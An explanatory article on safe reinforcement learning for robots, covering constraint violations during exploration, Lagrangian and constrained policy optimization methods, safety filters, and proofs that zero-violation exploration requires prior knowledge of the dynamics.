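# Exploring without constraint violations in safe reinforcement learning, and the knowledge of dynamics it requires

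## What do safe reinforcement learning and safe control each promise?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. It tries actions, receives a score for each, and shifts towards those that score well. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits that the agent must respect, such as a minimum distance from people. Safe control belongs to control engineering, the older discipline of steering machines by mathematical rules, and deals with keeping a machine inside such limits at every moment. Both are usually applied to robots, cars and drones. The two fields now overlap considerably, but they grew from opposite starting points, and their guarantees often mean different things.

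The difference matters most when the agent learns on a real machine. Crashing a simulated car harms nobody, and Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, accept that training in a good enough simulator removes the need for safe exploration. They add that perfect simulators are rare in robotics and autonomous driving. Some learning, even if only fine-tuning, then has to happen on the real system, where a mistake can injure someone.

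### A robot, an obstacle and two lines on the floor

For example, a wheeled robot might be driving straight towards an obstacle at 2 m/s. It must stay at least 0.5 m away, it cannot steer, and its brakes decelerate it at 4 m/s².

The robot's *state* is the information needed to predict what happens next, here its distance from the obstacle and its speed. An *action* is a command to brake, coast or accelerate for a short interval, say a tenth of a second. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, now usually a neural network. After every step the robot receives a *reward*, a number that might increase with the distance it has covered, and it learns by changing the policy to increase the total reward. The *dynamics* are the rule that gives the next state from the current state and action. If the robot coasts for a tenth of a second at 2 m/s, it ends up 0.2 m closer at the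 same speed; if it brakes fully, it ends up 0.18 m closer at 1.6 m/s.

*Exploration* means trying actions whose results are still uncertain. In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) train an agent to swing up and balance a pole on a moving cart. At each step, with a set probability, the agent takes a random action instead of the one it currently estimates to be best. Random actions, which for the robot near the obstacle may include full acceleration, sometimes spoil a run, but without them the agent would miss better ways of doing the task.

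The *safe set* contains the states that the user's specification allows, here every state with a distance of at least 0.5 m. A *constraint violation* occurs when the system enters any other state or incurs more cost than the specification allows.

A vehicle with speed v and braking strength b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, which for this robot at 2 m/s is 4/8 = 0.5 m. Since it must also stay 0.5 m from the obstacle, it has to start braking at least 1.0 m away. If it is 0.9 m away and still moving at 2 m/s, its state is allowed by the specification, but even under full braking it crosses the 0.5 m line about 0.28 seconds later at roughly 0.9 m/s. Luo and Ma (2022), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, call such a state *irrecoverable*, meaning that it is safe by the user's definition but no policy that starts there can avoid unsafe states forever. At 2 m/s, every allowed state closer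 than 1.0 m is irrecoverable. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so this boundary is at about 0.63 m for 1 m/s and about 1.63 m for 3 m/s.

The user can draw the 0.5 m line without knowing anything about the robot, but the 1.0 m line depends on the brakes. If a wet floor halves the braking strength, that line moves out to 1.5 m, so no one can place it without knowing the braking strength. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar case, a vehicle that approaches an obstacle too fast to stop, to explain why a controller must aim to stay in a smaller set than the one the user wrote down.

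Irrecoverable states also create a delay between a mistake and the violation it causes. If the robot coasts for one step from 1.1 m, it reaches 0.9 m without violating the constraint. The violation comes almost three steps later, when the robot may already be braking as hard as it can. An agent that attributes the violation to the last action before it would then wrongly blame braking instead of the earlier coasting.

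### Learning from mistakes, or knowing enough to avoid them

Model-free reinforcement learning, a common approach that builds no model of the dynamics, needs only a reward and a definition of the states and actions. It can find good behaviour on machines whose equations nobody has written down. However, Schoellig and colleagues describe the variants best suited to control as extremely data-hungry and "without any safety guarantees". The agent discovers the 1.0 m line by crossing it. Penalties don't prevent the first violations, because the agent receives a penalty only after a violation. Luo and Ma report that, on a set of small simulated tasks, several algorithms designed to reduce violations still needed hundreds of them to earn decent rewards.

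An engineer who has the equations can calculate the braking distance before the robot moves. From every state with a distance of at least 0.5 + v²/8, some action leads to another such state. A controller that always picks such an action keeps the robot in this set of states. Control engineers call this forward invariance, and barrier functions are a common tool for obtaining it. The guarantee holds throughout operation, including the first second.

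Safe control guarantees much less about how well the robot does its job, since a robot that stays parked meets the specification. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review of both fields, note that controllers built for the worst case usually perform poorly. They also point out that a safety guarantee can only come from the assumptions and structure in the problem statement. If the engineer's figure for the brakes is wrong, for example, the proof doesn't apply to the real robot.

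*Learn With Imagination* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a dilemma. The learning agent violates constraints and learns from those violations, while safe control avoids them but requires strong priors on the dynamics, which are hard to obtain in practice. A *dynamics prior* here means anything known about the dynamics before training, such as equations, bounds, smoothness or a simulator.

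Many researchers try to have both by adding a *monitor*, also called a safeguard, safety filter, safety layer or shield. A monitor checks each action that the learning policy proposes, the *nominal action*, and replaces it if it is unsafe. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three designs: replacing an unsafe action with some other safe action, replacing it with the safe action closest to the proposal, and offering the policy only safe actions. The policy needs no more knowledge of the dynamics than before, but the monitor must be given enough information to rule out coasting at 1.1 m.

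### What "zero violation" can mean

Researchers use "zero violation" and "safety throughout learning" for results that differ a great deal.

One difference is when safety must hold. The survey *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) treats training as a sequence of policies, each an update of the one before. Safety after convergence requires only the last policy to be safe, while safety during training requires every policy in the sequence to be safe. The weaker requirement is useful where early mistakes do little harm, because an agent that may enter unsafe states explores more widely and can end up with more reward. *Zero-violation exploration* is the strict version, which allows no violations from the first action to the last.

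Then there is the quantity that the constraint limits. Much of safe reinforcement learning uses the constrained Markov decision process, a framework that attaches a cost to each step and requires the expected total cost of an episode to stay within a budget d:

E[c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ d.

Suppose the robot may spend an average of at most d = 2 steps per episode closer than 0.5 m. A policy that keeps its distance for nine episodes and spends 20 steps too close in the tenth averages exactly 2, so it satisfies the constraint. A *state-wise constraint* has to hold at every time step, so the tenth episode would violate it at the first of those 20 steps. The survey argues that many physical limits are of this kind. For example, a robot holding a glass may let go only over a stable surface, because a single drop can break the glass even if the robot rarely drops one.

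When a safety guarantee applies is independent of what quantity it bounds, and readers can easily confuse the two. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove safety "throughout learning", meaning for every policy the agent runs from the first episode on, but they bound only the expected cost per episode. Their proof also assumes a starting policy whose expected cost is strictly below the budget, which excludes a budget of zero because costs are never negative. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, likewise bound expected cost in every episode. Both results are stronger than those of the many algorithms that satisfy the budget only at convergence, but neither rules out a collision in an individual episode, because both bound an expectation.

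The last difference is in the grounds for the claim. Brunke and colleagues rank guarantees on three levels: constraints that hold at all times, constraints that hold with at least a stated probability, and constraints that the method only encourages. Their lowest level includes bounds on expected total cost, as well as penalties.

At the middle level, a high probability of safety at each step can still mean a low probability of safety over a whole run. If each step is safe with probability 0.999 and failures are independent, a run of 1,000 steps finishes without a violation only about 37% of the time. Vignola and colleagues avoid this problem by stating a single confidence level for their learned model that covers all episodes.

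Observing no violations in an experiment is weaker evidence of safety than a proof, although it describes what actually happened. Luo and Ma observed no training violations on tasks with two to four state variables, but they state that they do not offer a formal guarantee because their method relies on neural-network steps that are hard to bound in the worst case. As a rule of thumb, zero failures in n independent trials are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 3/n, or about 1% for 300 trials. For the implicit safe set algorithm, a monitor that works with a simulator, Zhao and colleagues provide both a proof under stated assumptions and experiments without a violation.

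Having few violations is also different from having none. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports at least a hundredfold drop in training failures against established methods, on tasks that include a simulated walking robot with 17 state variables. That is a large improvement on a hard problem, but if the robot had 1,000 falls under an older method, a hundredfold drop would still leave ten.

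### How much can an agent know about the dynamics?

In their survey, Zhao and colleagues find that, among the methods they compare, those with stronger assumptions offer stronger guarantees, but that strong assumptions are hard to meet on complicated machines such as humanoid or snake robots. The table is ordered from the most knowledge required to the least, though the middle entries overlap and some methods combine them.

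| Dynamics prior | For the braking robot | What it permits before the first drive |
|---|---|---|
| White-box equations | Formulas for distance and speed, with 4 m/s² filled in | Computing the 1.0 m line on paper |
| Black-box simulator | A program that turns "1.1 m, 2 m/s, coast" into "0.9 m, 2 m/s" | Testing an action without taking it |
| Calibrated learned model | Braking strength somewhere between 3 and 5 m/s² | Drawing a cautious line at 1.17 m |
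| Safe starting policy | "Creep forward and stop 2 m away" | Collecting data near that behaviour |
| Nothing | A list of actions and a reward | No conclusion about any untried action |

With white-box dynamics, one can analyse and differentiate the equations, and so reason about all states at once. Black-box dynamics only return the next state for a given state and action. Zhao and colleagues have in mind a digital twin, meaning a detailed simulation of a particular machine, or a neural network that predicts its motion. A single query is not enough to show that an action is safe. The state returned in the table, 0.9 m at 2 m/s, is in the user's safe set, so a monitor that checked only this would allow the action. A simulator accurate enough to vet every action would also let the agent make its mistakes in simulation without harm, which weakens the case for exploring on the real machine.

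A calibrated model returns a region of possible next states that must contain the true one, and the controller plans for the worst state in that region. If the brakes might deliver only 3 m/s², the robot needs 0.67 m to stop and has to brake by 1.17 m. Once data narrow the range to 3.8 to 4.2 m/s², it can wait until about 1.03 m to brake. Yang and colleagues base their account of safe exploration on a loop in which better data reduce the model's uncertainty, and lower uncertainty lets the agent go to more places, where it can collect more data.

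Calibration requires assumptions beyond the data, however. Vignola and colleagues derive it from a known bound on the difference between the true dynamics and a prior model, which limits both how large and how irregular that difference can be. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) says that methods that learn a model safely usually need a coarse dynamics model and an initial safe set with a backup controller to start with. For hard guarantees, Krasowski and colleagues require a model that covers everything safety-relevant the real system might do, and they consider provably safe reinforcement learning inapplicable where no such model exists.

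Methods that start from a safe policy still rely on assumptions about the dynamics, although requiring such a policy seems a much smaller demand. Luo and Ma start with a safe policy that earns almost no reward, and with no dynamics model or earlier data. They assume that the model the agent learns is calibrated, but do not prove it. Wendl and colleagues require more of the starting policy, which must meet the cost limit under every dynamics model consistent with the agent's prior knowledge. Someone must therefore specify that range of models beforehand, from old data or from a simulator with a known error.

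At the bottom of the table, the agent knows which actions are available but not what they do. In a car, for example, it wouldn't know which pedal is the brake. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) treats the inability to guarantee hard state-wise safety during training without prior knowledge of the dynamics as a fundamental limitation. Yang and colleagues call such a guarantee "almost impossible", arguing that an agent without a model can find out which transitions are unsafe only by trying them.

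## Why does learning from a cost signal violate constraints?

A designer can tell the agent when it has violated a constraint by attaching a cost to every forbidden step. The agent then learns to collect reward while keeping its cost low. This approach needs no knowledge of the dynamics, which explains much of its popularity. However, the agent violates constraints during training and usually continues to do so occasionally afterwards. A decade of better algorithms has made these violations rarer but has not eliminated them.

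### Reward with a budget

In the constrained Markov decision process, the budget d on expected cost comes with a reward to maximise. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, write the problem as follows for a policy π:

maximise J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

subject to J_C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d.

The discount factor γ, a number slightly below one, makes later steps count for less. For the braking robot, r could be the distance covered in a step, and c could be 1 for each step the robot spends closer than 0.5 m to the obstacle and 0 otherwise.

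The agent cannot calculate J_C without the dynamics, so it estimates J_C by running its current policy for a batch of episodes and averaging the costs. It then changes the policy a little and starts again. The algorithms differ in how they use the estimate.

*Lagrangian methods* turn the budget into a price. They train the policy on r − νc, where the multiplier ν is the price of one unit of cost, and after each batch they adjust the price with a step size α:

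ν ← max(0, ν + α(J_C − d)).

Suppose, ignoring discounting, that the limit is 2 forbidden steps per episode, the penalty for each is 0.1, α is 0.05, and the robot has averaged 6 steps per episode too close to the obstacle. The new penalty is 0.1 + 0.05 × (6 − 2) = 0.3, so the next policy update weighs each forbidden step three times as heavily. If the average then drops to 5, the penalty rises to 0.45. It keeps rising until the average falls below 2, and then it starts to fall. The robot drives too close to the obstacle in every batch until the penalty is high enough.

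Achiam and colleagues point out that such a scheme guarantees the cost limit only for the policy at convergence. In one of their tasks, a simulated four-legged robot stayed roughly within the limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run. Running required a much higher multiplier, and the multiplier did not rise fast enough. On simpler tasks, starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the agent within the limit but substantially reduced its reward. Results were even more sensitive to the multiplier's value when it was fixed. With a fixed value of 1, the four-legged robot incurred massive costs, and with a value of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

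*Constrained policy optimization*, or CPO, the algorithm that Achiam and colleagues proposed instead, works out the trade-off afresh at every update. It allows only policies close to the current one, inside what they call a trust region, and picks the one with the best predicted reward whose predicted cost stays within the limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives a simplified form:

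maximise gᵀΔ subject to J_C + bᵀΔ ≤ d and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ.

Here Δ is the change in the policy's parameters, g and b are the estimated gradients of reward and cost, H converts a change in parameters into a change in behaviour, and δ is the largest change in behaviour allowed.

For example, the robot's policy might have one adjustable number, the distance from an obstacle at which it begins to brake. Its average cost is 1.5 against a budget of 2, and braking 10 cm later is estimated from the last batch to add 0.4. CPO then moves the braking point at most 12.5 cm closer to the obstacle, even if the trust region would permit 20 cm. But the estimate holds only near the old policy. If the true cost after the move is 2.3, the robot is over budget, and the next update has to make it brake earlier. When no policy in the trust region is predicted to meet the budget, CPO ignores reward for one step and only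 reduces cost.

Achiam and colleagues prove a ceiling on the overshoot for the idealised update:

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)².

The quantity ε is roughly the largest change in expected future cost, in any state, from letting the new policy pick one action instead of the old policy. With the common settings γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.02, the extra term is 1,980ε. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative once ε passes about 0.05. In the experiments, CPO did far better than the bound guarantees, keeping average cost close to the limit while the Lagrangian baseline swung above and below it. But *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) notes that approximation errors force CPO to take extra steps to recover from violations, and that these steps do not always work well.

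### Averages and late signals

Part of the problem is that J_C is an average, so it can be low even for a policy that always fails from one rare starting position. Discounting also gives later failures less weight. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts for less than 1% as much as a collision at the start.

The other part of the problem is timing, which a better objective cannot fix. *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual cost as a pulse that arrives only after the dangerous action. A robot that has stopped 3 m from the obstacle, then 2 m, then 1.5 m, has recorded a cost of zero every time. Its estimates of J_C and the slope b are therefore both zero, and the Lagrange multiplier does not rise. If reward increases with distance covered, both algorithms push the robot closer, because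 the data would be the same if there were no obstacle. CPO's trust region only makes the approach more gradual.

Ma and colleagues see the same difficulty at the end of training. Once a policy stops violating constraints, it no longer receives the penalties that show where the danger is. In their experiments, the standard algorithms still violated constraints at a low rate when training ended, which they interpret as a sign that these algorithms need a steady supply of cost signals.

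### Why not set the limit to zero?

In theory, a cost limit of d = 0 solves the averaging problem. Costs are never negative, so an expected cost of exactly zero means that violations have probability zero, as Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) observe in *SB-TRPO*. But the agent can only estimate the expected cost. A typical batch of 30,000 steps may contain as few as 30 full-length episodes, and a policy with a true failure rate of about 10% could still produce 30 clean episodes. A zero limit also doesn't make the signal arrive earlier, because the measured cost before the first violation is zero, which satisfies a limit of 0 as well as a limit of 2.

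Setting the cost limit d to zero makes learning harder. In the Lagrangian update, J_C − d can then never be negative, so the multiplier never decreases, and it increases only when the agent commits another violation. Wagner and colleagues report that Lagrangian methods tend to produce policies that are either unsafe or too cautious to complete the task, depending on the penalty.

In a small example constructed for CPO, the agent first decides whether to enter a place that offers reward but also contains one costly action, and once inside it decides whether to take that action. The best policy always enters and always avoids the costly action. An agent that still sometimes takes it can learn to reduce cost by entering less often instead of by avoiding the action. When the cost limit is zero, CPO's updates can never make entering more likely, so an agent that starts out entering half the time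 can never earn more than half of the best possible reward.

### Bounding the worst moment of an episode

*State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, or SCPO, tackles the averaging directly by replacing the total cost of an episode with its largest single cost. The obstacle is mathematical: the theory behind CPO applies to sums, and a maximum isn't one. SCPO gets around this by carrying a running record M of the highest cost so far and charging the agent only for increases:

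D = max(c − M, 0).

If the costs in an episode are 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, the charges are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0 and 0.1. They add up to 0.4, the maximum, whereas the ordinary total is 1.0. Since the maximum is now a sum of charges, a CPO-style update can limit it. (The same device works for other signals. Sun and colleagues apply it to an "imaginary" cost, a measure of the harm a proposed action would have done had a monitor let it through.)

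SCPO adds a safety margin to each update, which gives it a stronger theorem than CPO's. If the update has an exact solution, the new policy's *expected* maximum cost is at most the chosen limit w. When w = 0, only a policy whose expected maximum cost is exactly zero meets this limit. If the update has no solution, the practical algorithm instead reduces cost, as CPO does.

The constraint also applies only in expectation. If the cost is 1 for touching an obstacle and 0 otherwise, an episode's maximum cost is 1 whenever it contains any contact, so the expected maximum is the fraction of episodes with a collision. A limit of 0.05 therefore allows a collision in one episode out of twenty. A safety engineer can at least interpret this fraction, unlike a discounted total.

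The experiments used 14 simulated navigation tasks and set the cost limit to zero for every constrained method. The table gives the average cost per episode of the final policies on five of these tasks. The robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step it is in contact with a pillar. It can pass through hazards, but the cost rises the deeper it enters. The safety layer is a learned action filter.

| Task | No constraint | Lagrangian | Safety layer | CPO | SCPO |
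|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, 1 pillar | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.004 |
| Point robot, 8 pillars | 3.48 | 0.66 | 1.53 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Swimming robot, 8 hazards | 0.48 | 0.42 | 9.60 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Drone, 8 hazards | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| Four-legged robot, 8 hazards | 0.19 | 0.17 | 4.13 | 0.13 | 0.03 |

SCPO had the lowest final cost on 12 of the 14 tasks, with rewards close to the other methods'. No method reached zero cost on any task. The figures average only two training runs per method, so small gaps mean little, but some gaps are large. *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark of safe learning algorithms, describes a variant of CPO that first takes the best step for reward and then projects the policy back onto the constraint. This variant has a proven upper bound on violation, yet on the eight-pillar task it finished with a cost of 6.63, nearly twice that of the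 learner with no constraint.

Final costs also leave out violations earlier in training. On the eight-pillar task, SCPO's cost averaged 0.0024 per step over six million training steps, so the robot spent roughly 14,000 steps touching a pillar. The same calculation for CPO gives about 100,000 steps. Either number is acceptable in simulation but not on a real robot. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* strongly recommends adding an explicit safety monitor for safety-critical deployment.

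A successor limits the spread of outcomes as well as their mean. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, require

mean + k · variance ≤ w

for the maximum cost in an episode. An episode then stays below w with probability at least 1 − 1/(k²ψ + 1), where ψ is the smallest variance that can occur. If ψ is 0.01, for example, k = 30 gives 90% confidence. This removes much of the room for rare disasters behind a good average, and it needs no dynamics model. But the theorem assumes that ψ is above zero, and for costs that are never negative the left-hand side is then above zero too. In the example it is at least 0.3. So the guarantee can't cover a limit of exactly zero, and the agent still has to estimate both mean and variance from episodes it has already run.

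### Learning to predict danger

An agent could learn to predict the cost instead of waiting for it. A *safety critic* is a neural network that takes a state and a proposed action and estimates how likely a later constraint violation is. One design rejects actions whose predicted risk is too high and draws new ones from the policy until one passes. The safety layer in the table uses a linear approximation of the learned cost and changes the action just enough to satisfy the constraint under that approximation.

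Recovery RL, which Thananjeyan and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses one policy to pursue the task and another to return the agent to safety. The second policy takes over when a critic estimates that the first one's proposed action is too risky. The critic is first trained on earlier data that include violations, so someone or something must already have made those mistakes. Such data may already exist for a machine with a history of accidents, but for a new machine they have to be collected. Collecting them under supervision may be much cheaper than letting the agent make the mistakes during training.

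A critic's accuracy depends on the examples it learns from. In the SCPO comparison, the two critic-based methods ran without a constraint for the first third of training to collect data. Even then, the safety layer finished with around twenty times the cost of the unconstrained learner on the swimming and four-legged robots. The reported explanation is that its linear approximation breaks down when the dynamics are strongly nonlinear. The safety layer did well on the drone, beating SCPO on two of the three drone tasks, but an agent without a model can't know in advance where the approximation will be poor.

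The safe set actor-critic (SSAC) of Ma and colleagues gives the agent a more informative signal. The designer writes down a *safety index* φ, a number that rises as danger approaches. For collisions they use

φ = σ + d_minⁿ − dⁿ − k·ḋ,

where d is the distance to the obstacle, d_min the smallest allowed distance, and ḋ the rate at which the distance changes, which is negative when the robot is closing in. The parameters σ, n and k are for the designer to choose. The agent must keep φ at or below zero, or bring it down if it is positive.

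For the braking robot with d_min = 0.5, σ = 0, n = 2 and k = 0.5, φ is 0.25 − 1.69 + 1 = −0.44 at 2 m/s and 1.3 m. After the robot coasts for a tenth of a second, it is at 1.1 m and φ is 0.04. The index is now above zero, but the robot is still 0.6 m from the forbidden zone and can still stop. The agent can therefore learn that coasting there is a mistake without entering the zone, and it can learn this way from every ordinary step. SSAC trains one network to predict how each action will change the index, and a second to set a separate Lagrange multiplier for each state instead of one for the whole task.

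However, the designer has to build the early warning into φ. At 3 m/s, the same parameters allow the robot to be 1.33 m away, but it needs 1.63 m to stop in time. A formula that works for slow driving is wrong for fast driving, and choosing a good one requires some knowledge of the brakes. Ma and colleagues take their parameters from a design rule developed for the implicit safe set algorithm. SSAC is model-free in that it learns the effects of actions from samples, but the shape of φ already contains information about the robot.

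Ma and colleagues tested SSAC with a point robot on four navigation tasks, with five training runs each. Its converged policies had no violations, while those from CPO and two Lagrangian methods still had a few. SSAC earned somewhat less reward, partly because some of the other methods drove straight through the hazards. It also committed a few violations early in training, before its networks had learned anything useful, and the researchers say they cannot guarantee training without violations.

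In a second test, the car had to turn left at a simulated copy of a real road junction, and a cost rate of about 0.5% remained. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the traffic simulator, in which other vehicles occasionally ran into the car after it had stopped. They may well be right, but the claim of zero violations then depends on not counting those collisions.

The hardware-in-the-loop test ran the trained network on a computing unit made for autonomous vehicles, connected to a PC that simulated the traffic. At each step the PC sent observations and the unit sent back steering and acceleration commands. The test also added noise to the observations, with standard deviations of up to 0.2 m for the positions of other cars and 5.6° for their headings. The index condition held at every noise level. In a conflict with a fast oncoming car, SSAC either waited or passed with a small gap, while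 the CPO policy shown collided. The test shows that the policy runs on realistic hardware and tolerates moderate sensor noise, but it involved no physical car and no learning on the device.

### From Safety Gym to 2026

Many of these comparisons use tasks from OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) or its descendants. OpenAI released the suite to measure progress towards agents that respect safety constraints *while* training. In the accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei expected that, because the real world is hard to simulate, training would move out of simulators and into places where mistakes matter.

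Much of the later work relaxed that goal. Wagner and colleagues note that most researchers allow a positive cost, for example 25 per episode on Safety Gymnasium, the suite's modern successor. They argue that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable and aim for zero cost. Each update in their algorithm must achieve only a set fraction of the available cost reduction, which leaves the rest of the step free to improve reward and avoids the trap in their example. They prove that an idealised version converges to zero cost in problems with finitely many states and actions, provided a zero-cost policy exists, and they report high safety with strong task performance on Safety Gymnasium. However, these results concern the safety of the finished policy. Wagner and colleagues assume that training happens in simulation or somewhere violations do no harm, and they declare safe exploration outside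 their scope.

The 2026 literature doesn't claim more for the older methods either. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes CPO as bounding the worst-case size of a violation at each update, which does not guarantee that none occurs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns readers not to confuse Lagrangian training with a hard safety filter, and advises that physical systems often still need safeguards during training and deployment. Some evidence for that advice comes from Safety Gymnasium itself, where *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* reports that even approximate filters greatly reduced or eliminated training violations, while task performance matched or exceeded that of the constrained learners.

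## Can an agent with no prior knowledge explore without violations?

All the algorithms in the previous section learn what is unsafe by violating constraints. If the agent starts with no knowledge, no algorithm can avoid this, as a small example proves.

### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose a parked robot can either wait or press a button. Waiting is safe and earns nothing. In one of two possible worlds, the button opens a door to a workspace where the robot earns 1 point per step. In the other, the button opens a hatch and the robot falls down a stairwell. Until the robot presses the button, its sensors give the same readings in both worlds.

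An agent that guarantees it will never fall must never press the button in the hatch world. Its choices can depend only on its observations and perhaps on random numbers, and both are the same in the two worlds until it presses the button. It therefore never presses the button in the door world either, and after T steps it has missed T points. Accepting a small risk barely helps, because an agent with at most a 1% chance of ever pressing the button in the hatch world also has at most a 1% chance in the door world, where it misses at least 99% of the available reward on average. More computing power doesn't help, because the agent's data don't distinguish the two worlds.

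The agent is worse off if it has no safe way to wait. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) describes the "Heaven or Hell problem", credited to earlier work by Plaut and colleagues, in which one of two actions has unbounded positive reward, the other has unbounded negative reward, and the agent can only guess which is which. The braking robot would face a similar problem if it had two unlabelled pedals, a brake and an accelerator, and had to press one immediately to avoid a crash. If it presses the left pedal with probability p, it crashes with probability 1 − p if that pedal is the brake and p if it is the accelerator. No choice of p makes the probability of a crash less than one half in both cases.

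### When safe actions teach too little

Most agents have more than two actions, and trying the safe ones may reveal something about the others. Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, determine when this information is enough. In each of T rounds, their learner picks an action a and receives a noisy measurement of f\*(a). The action is safe if f\*(a) ≤ 0. The learner doesn't know f\*, but it knows a class F of functions that includes f\*, and it knows some actions that are safe under every function in F. Its *regret* is its total loss minus the total loss of the best safe action.

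Their Proposition 4.6 concerns a set P\* of actions, including those the learner knows to be safe, with three properties:

- Every action in P\* is safe.
- For every action outside P\*, some function in F agrees with f\* on all of P\* but makes that action unsafe.
- Every action in P\* is worse than the best safe action by at least c\* per round.

If such a set exists, any learner that guarantees safety in every round, even if only with high probability, has

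Regret ≥ c\* · T.

The proof lets the learner know from the start that all of P\* is safe, which can only help it. By repeating these actions the learner can average out the noise, so at best it ends up knowing f\* exactly on P\*. But for any action outside P\*, some function in F agrees with f\* on P\* and makes the action unsafe. The learner can't rule that function out, so it can't guarantee that the action is safe and must never take it. It stays inside P\* and loses at least c\* in every round. If c\* is 0.2, it loses at least 2,000 over 10,000 rounds, and its average loss never falls below 0.2. In the button example, P\* contains only waiting, and c\* is 1.

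Sridharan and Yoo also give an example in which the learner learns nothing from the known-safe action. A one-dimensional version could be a robot with a speed command a between −1 (full speed backwards) and 1 (full speed forwards). The constraint is f·a ≤ 0, where f is an unknown number between −1 and 1, and the only command known to be safe is 0. At a = 0, f·a is zero for every f, so standing still reveals nothing about f.

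If the constraint is f·a ≤ 0.1 instead, every command between −0.1 and 0.1 is safe, whatever f is. The robot can creep forward and measure f. Once its measurements place f between 0.15 and 0.25, it knows that every forward command up to 0.1/0.25 = 0.4 is safe. For linear losses and linear constraints of this kind, Sridharan and Yoo give an algorithm whose regret over T rounds grows only as (n/b)√T, ignoring logarithmic factors, so four times as many rounds halve the average regret. Here n is the number of dimensions and b is the initial room for manoeuvre, 0.1 in the example. The robot starts both problems equally uncertain about f, but it can learn about risky actions from safe ones only in the second.

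They also show that much of the difficulty disappears if the learner only has to keep the constraint small on average over the rounds. It can then take any action that might be safe and correct itself later.

Their setting has no states, and they leave reinforcement learning to future work. The impossibility result still applies to reinforcement learning, because a problem without states is a reinforcement learning problem with one state. The positive result doesn't carry over automatically, because with several states an action can cause damage much later.

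### What an agent can know instead

Every way around the impossibility gives the agent some of the missing information. Telling it the exact constraint is enough if there are no states. With states, the agent also needs to know enough about the dynamics to avoid irrecoverable states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (Wei, Liu and Ying, 2023) compares two earlier methods that keep every step safe with high probability. One requires a known safe action for every state, and the other requires a known network of states, actions and transitions that are all safe.

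A safe baseline policy helps if it has *slack*, meaning that its cost is below the limit by a known amount. Suppose an episode lasts 10 steps, the robot may spend an average of 2 of them too close to the obstacle, and a known cautious policy averages 0.5. An untested policy can't average more than 10. The agent can therefore run an untested policy in a fraction p of its episodes as long as

0.5(1 − p) + 10p ≤ 2,

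which allows p up to about 16%. Liaw and Plaut point out that this relies on two assumptions, a bound on the violation in any one step and a known amount of slack. Together they let the agent explore aggressively with some known probability. However, this keeps only the average within the limit. In an episode with an untested policy, the robot may spend all 10 steps against the obstacle. If the limit is zero, there is no slack and p has to be zero too.

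Smoothness lets the agent infer safety from nearby measurements. For example, the braking robot could always start braking 1.0 m from the obstacle and try different speeds. At 1 m/s it stops with 0.375 m to spare before the 0.5 m line. If the agent knows that each extra 1 m/s uses up at most 0.75 m of this margin, it can safely try 1.5 m/s. There it measures a margin of about 0.22 m, so it can go up to 1.79 m/s, and after measuring again, to 1.92 m/s. The steps shrink as the robot approaches its true limit of 2 m/s. Algorithms that grow a safe region from a starting policy use similar reasoning. But the agent must be given the figure of 0.75, which depends on the top speed and on how weak the brakes could be. If the figure is too low, the robot can cross the line even when it follows the method correctly.

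Another option is to require a return path. Liaw and Plaut note that most theory of sequential decisions assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake, for instance because each episode starts afresh or because every state can be reached from every other. The second condition is a form of *ergodicity*. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) argues that most physical systems don't satisfy it, since they would break before the agent had explored much. The paper instead uses ergodicity to define safety, so the agent may leave its starting point only if it can get back with at least a chosen probability. The agent calculates this probability from a belief about the dynamics, which assigns a probability to each possible version of them.

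Moldovan and Abbeel prove that finding the best way to explore among all policies that meet this condition is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Their algorithm is efficient because it considers only some of the safe policies, but it can therefore miss better ways to explore. They tested it on problems including the exploration of Martian terrain. Requiring a return path protects a rover from craters it can't climb out of, but it doesn't rule out harm that leaves the rover able to return, such as hitting a person. The calculated probability of return can also be wrong if the belief used to calculate it is wrong.

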